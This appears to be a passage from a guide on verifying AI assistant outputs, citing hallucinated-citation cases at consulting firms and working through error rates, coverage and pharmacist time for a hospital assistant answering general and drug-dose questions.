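KPMG already had a rule that should have prevented this. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* quotes the firm as saying that it expects staff to follow its guidelines on AI, including "human oversight to validate content and verify independent sources". GPTZero suspects that nobody checked the citations, the claims or the sources. If so, human review had a miss rate of 100%. Such a rule is easier to enforce if the reviewer must paste in the supporting sentence for every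 claim, because a blank entry can then stop publication.

The errors also spread. Trade publications and a Czech newspaper repeated material from the report, and GPTZero showed ChatGPT and Gemini citing it. A checker that searches the web could now find several pages that support a false claim, all copied from the report. A builder who counts agreeing sources should count only those that got the information independently.

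Besides the KPMG case, City AM describes a study that EY withdrew and a partial refund that Deloitte gave the Australian government. TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* reports invented citations and footnotes in several PwC publications. Outside experts also miss hallucinated citations. According to Fortune (2026), papers containing them passed peer review and appeared in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Peer reviewers presumably spend their time on a paper's methods and seldom look up its references.

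### A design for general questions

Suppose staff ask the assistant where to find a form, how to store a drug or whom to call about a side effect. Most mistakes on these questions waste time rather than hurt a patient, so the hospital wants quick answers without involving a pharmacist.

The assistant searches the guidelines and writes an answer with one model call. A program checks that the cited page is current, and a small detector then checks that the answer is grounded in the guidelines. If either finds a problem, the assistant withholds its answer and gives the nurse the guideline page instead.

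Take 1,000 questions with the usual 860 right drafts, 100 wrong ones and 40 refusals, and assume the following:

- 80 of the wrong drafts conflict with the retrieved page or add something to it. The grounding check catches 80% of these, or 64.
- 8 follow an old version of a page, and the version lookup catches them all.
- 12 match a current page that is itself out of date, is for the wrong patient or omits a condition. Nothing catches these.
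- The grounding check wrongly flags 10% of the right drafts, or 86. The lookup raises no false alarms.

The assistant then delivers 774 right answers and $16 + 12 = 28$ wrong ones. Coverage is 80%, and the residual error rate is 28 out of 802, or 3.5%. The checks stop 72 wrong answers and withhold 86 right ones, which is acceptable when the nurse gets the page anyway. If the search takes half a second, the draft four seconds and the checks another half second, the delay is about five seconds.

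A verification chain would add several calls and several seconds. It might catch some of the 16 misreadings that the grounding check misses, but would probably miss most of the other 12 because it would use the same pages.

### A design for doses

With that design, 1,000 dose questions from nurses would produce 28 wrong answers, and almost 200 would get no dose. In a safer design, the model does not write common doses.

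Pharmacists first build a table with one row for each combination of drug and patient group. When a nurse enters a question, the model only identifies the drug, the age group and the kidney function, and prompts the nurse for any that are missing. The nurse confirms these details on the screen, and a program then prints the dose from the matching row.

Some questions, such as how to switch a patient from another drug, can't be answered from the table. For these, the assistant finds the relevant pages and drafts an answer, but a pharmacist works out the dose from the pages before seeing the draft. A separate grounding check adds little here, because the pharmacist reads the source every time.

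Suppose the table covers 700 of 1,000 dose questions. The model gets a detail wrong in 14 of those 700 answers, and the nurse misses 5 of these errors. Another 3 answers come from outdated rows, which leaves 8 wrong doses in total.

The other 300 questions are harder. Assume that the model drafts 225 right answers and 60 wrong ones, and declines the other 15. If the pharmacist reaches the same wrong dose as the draft in 5% of the 60 cases and resolves every disagreement correctly, 3 wrong answers get through. The 15 refusals go to the pharmacy as ordinary enquiries and don't count as covered.

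| Per 1,000 questions | Drafts with no checks | General design | Dose design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers delivered | 860 | 774 | 974 |
| Wrong answers delivered | 100 | 28 | 11 |
| Coverage | 96% | 80% | 98.5% |
| Residual error rate | 10.4% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Language-model calls per question | 1 | 1, plus a small detector | 1.3 on average |
| Delay | 4.5 seconds | 5 seconds | About 6 seconds from the table, 10 minutes or more from a pharmacist |
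| Pharmacists' time | None | None | 19 hours, at 4 minutes a question |

These results depend on the assumptions, so the hospital should replace each assumption with a figure from its own test. The assumption about the pharmacist matters most. If pharmacists read the draft first, they might need only two minutes a question but miss 20% of the wrong drafts instead of 5%. The hospital would save 9.5 hours a month but deliver 20 wrong doses instead of 11, so each extra hour spent on the slower method prevents about one wrong dose.

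The design also needs a pharmacist on call at night, when a nurse may not be able to wait. For urgent questions, the assistant should show the guideline page immediately and hold back its own draft.

Another model call would do little about the 11 wrong doses that remain. Nurses might catch some of the 5 they now miss if the screen showed the patient's latest kidney test beside the details they are asked to confirm. A pharmacist has to compare the table with the manufacturers' current leaflets to correct the 3 that come from outdated rows.
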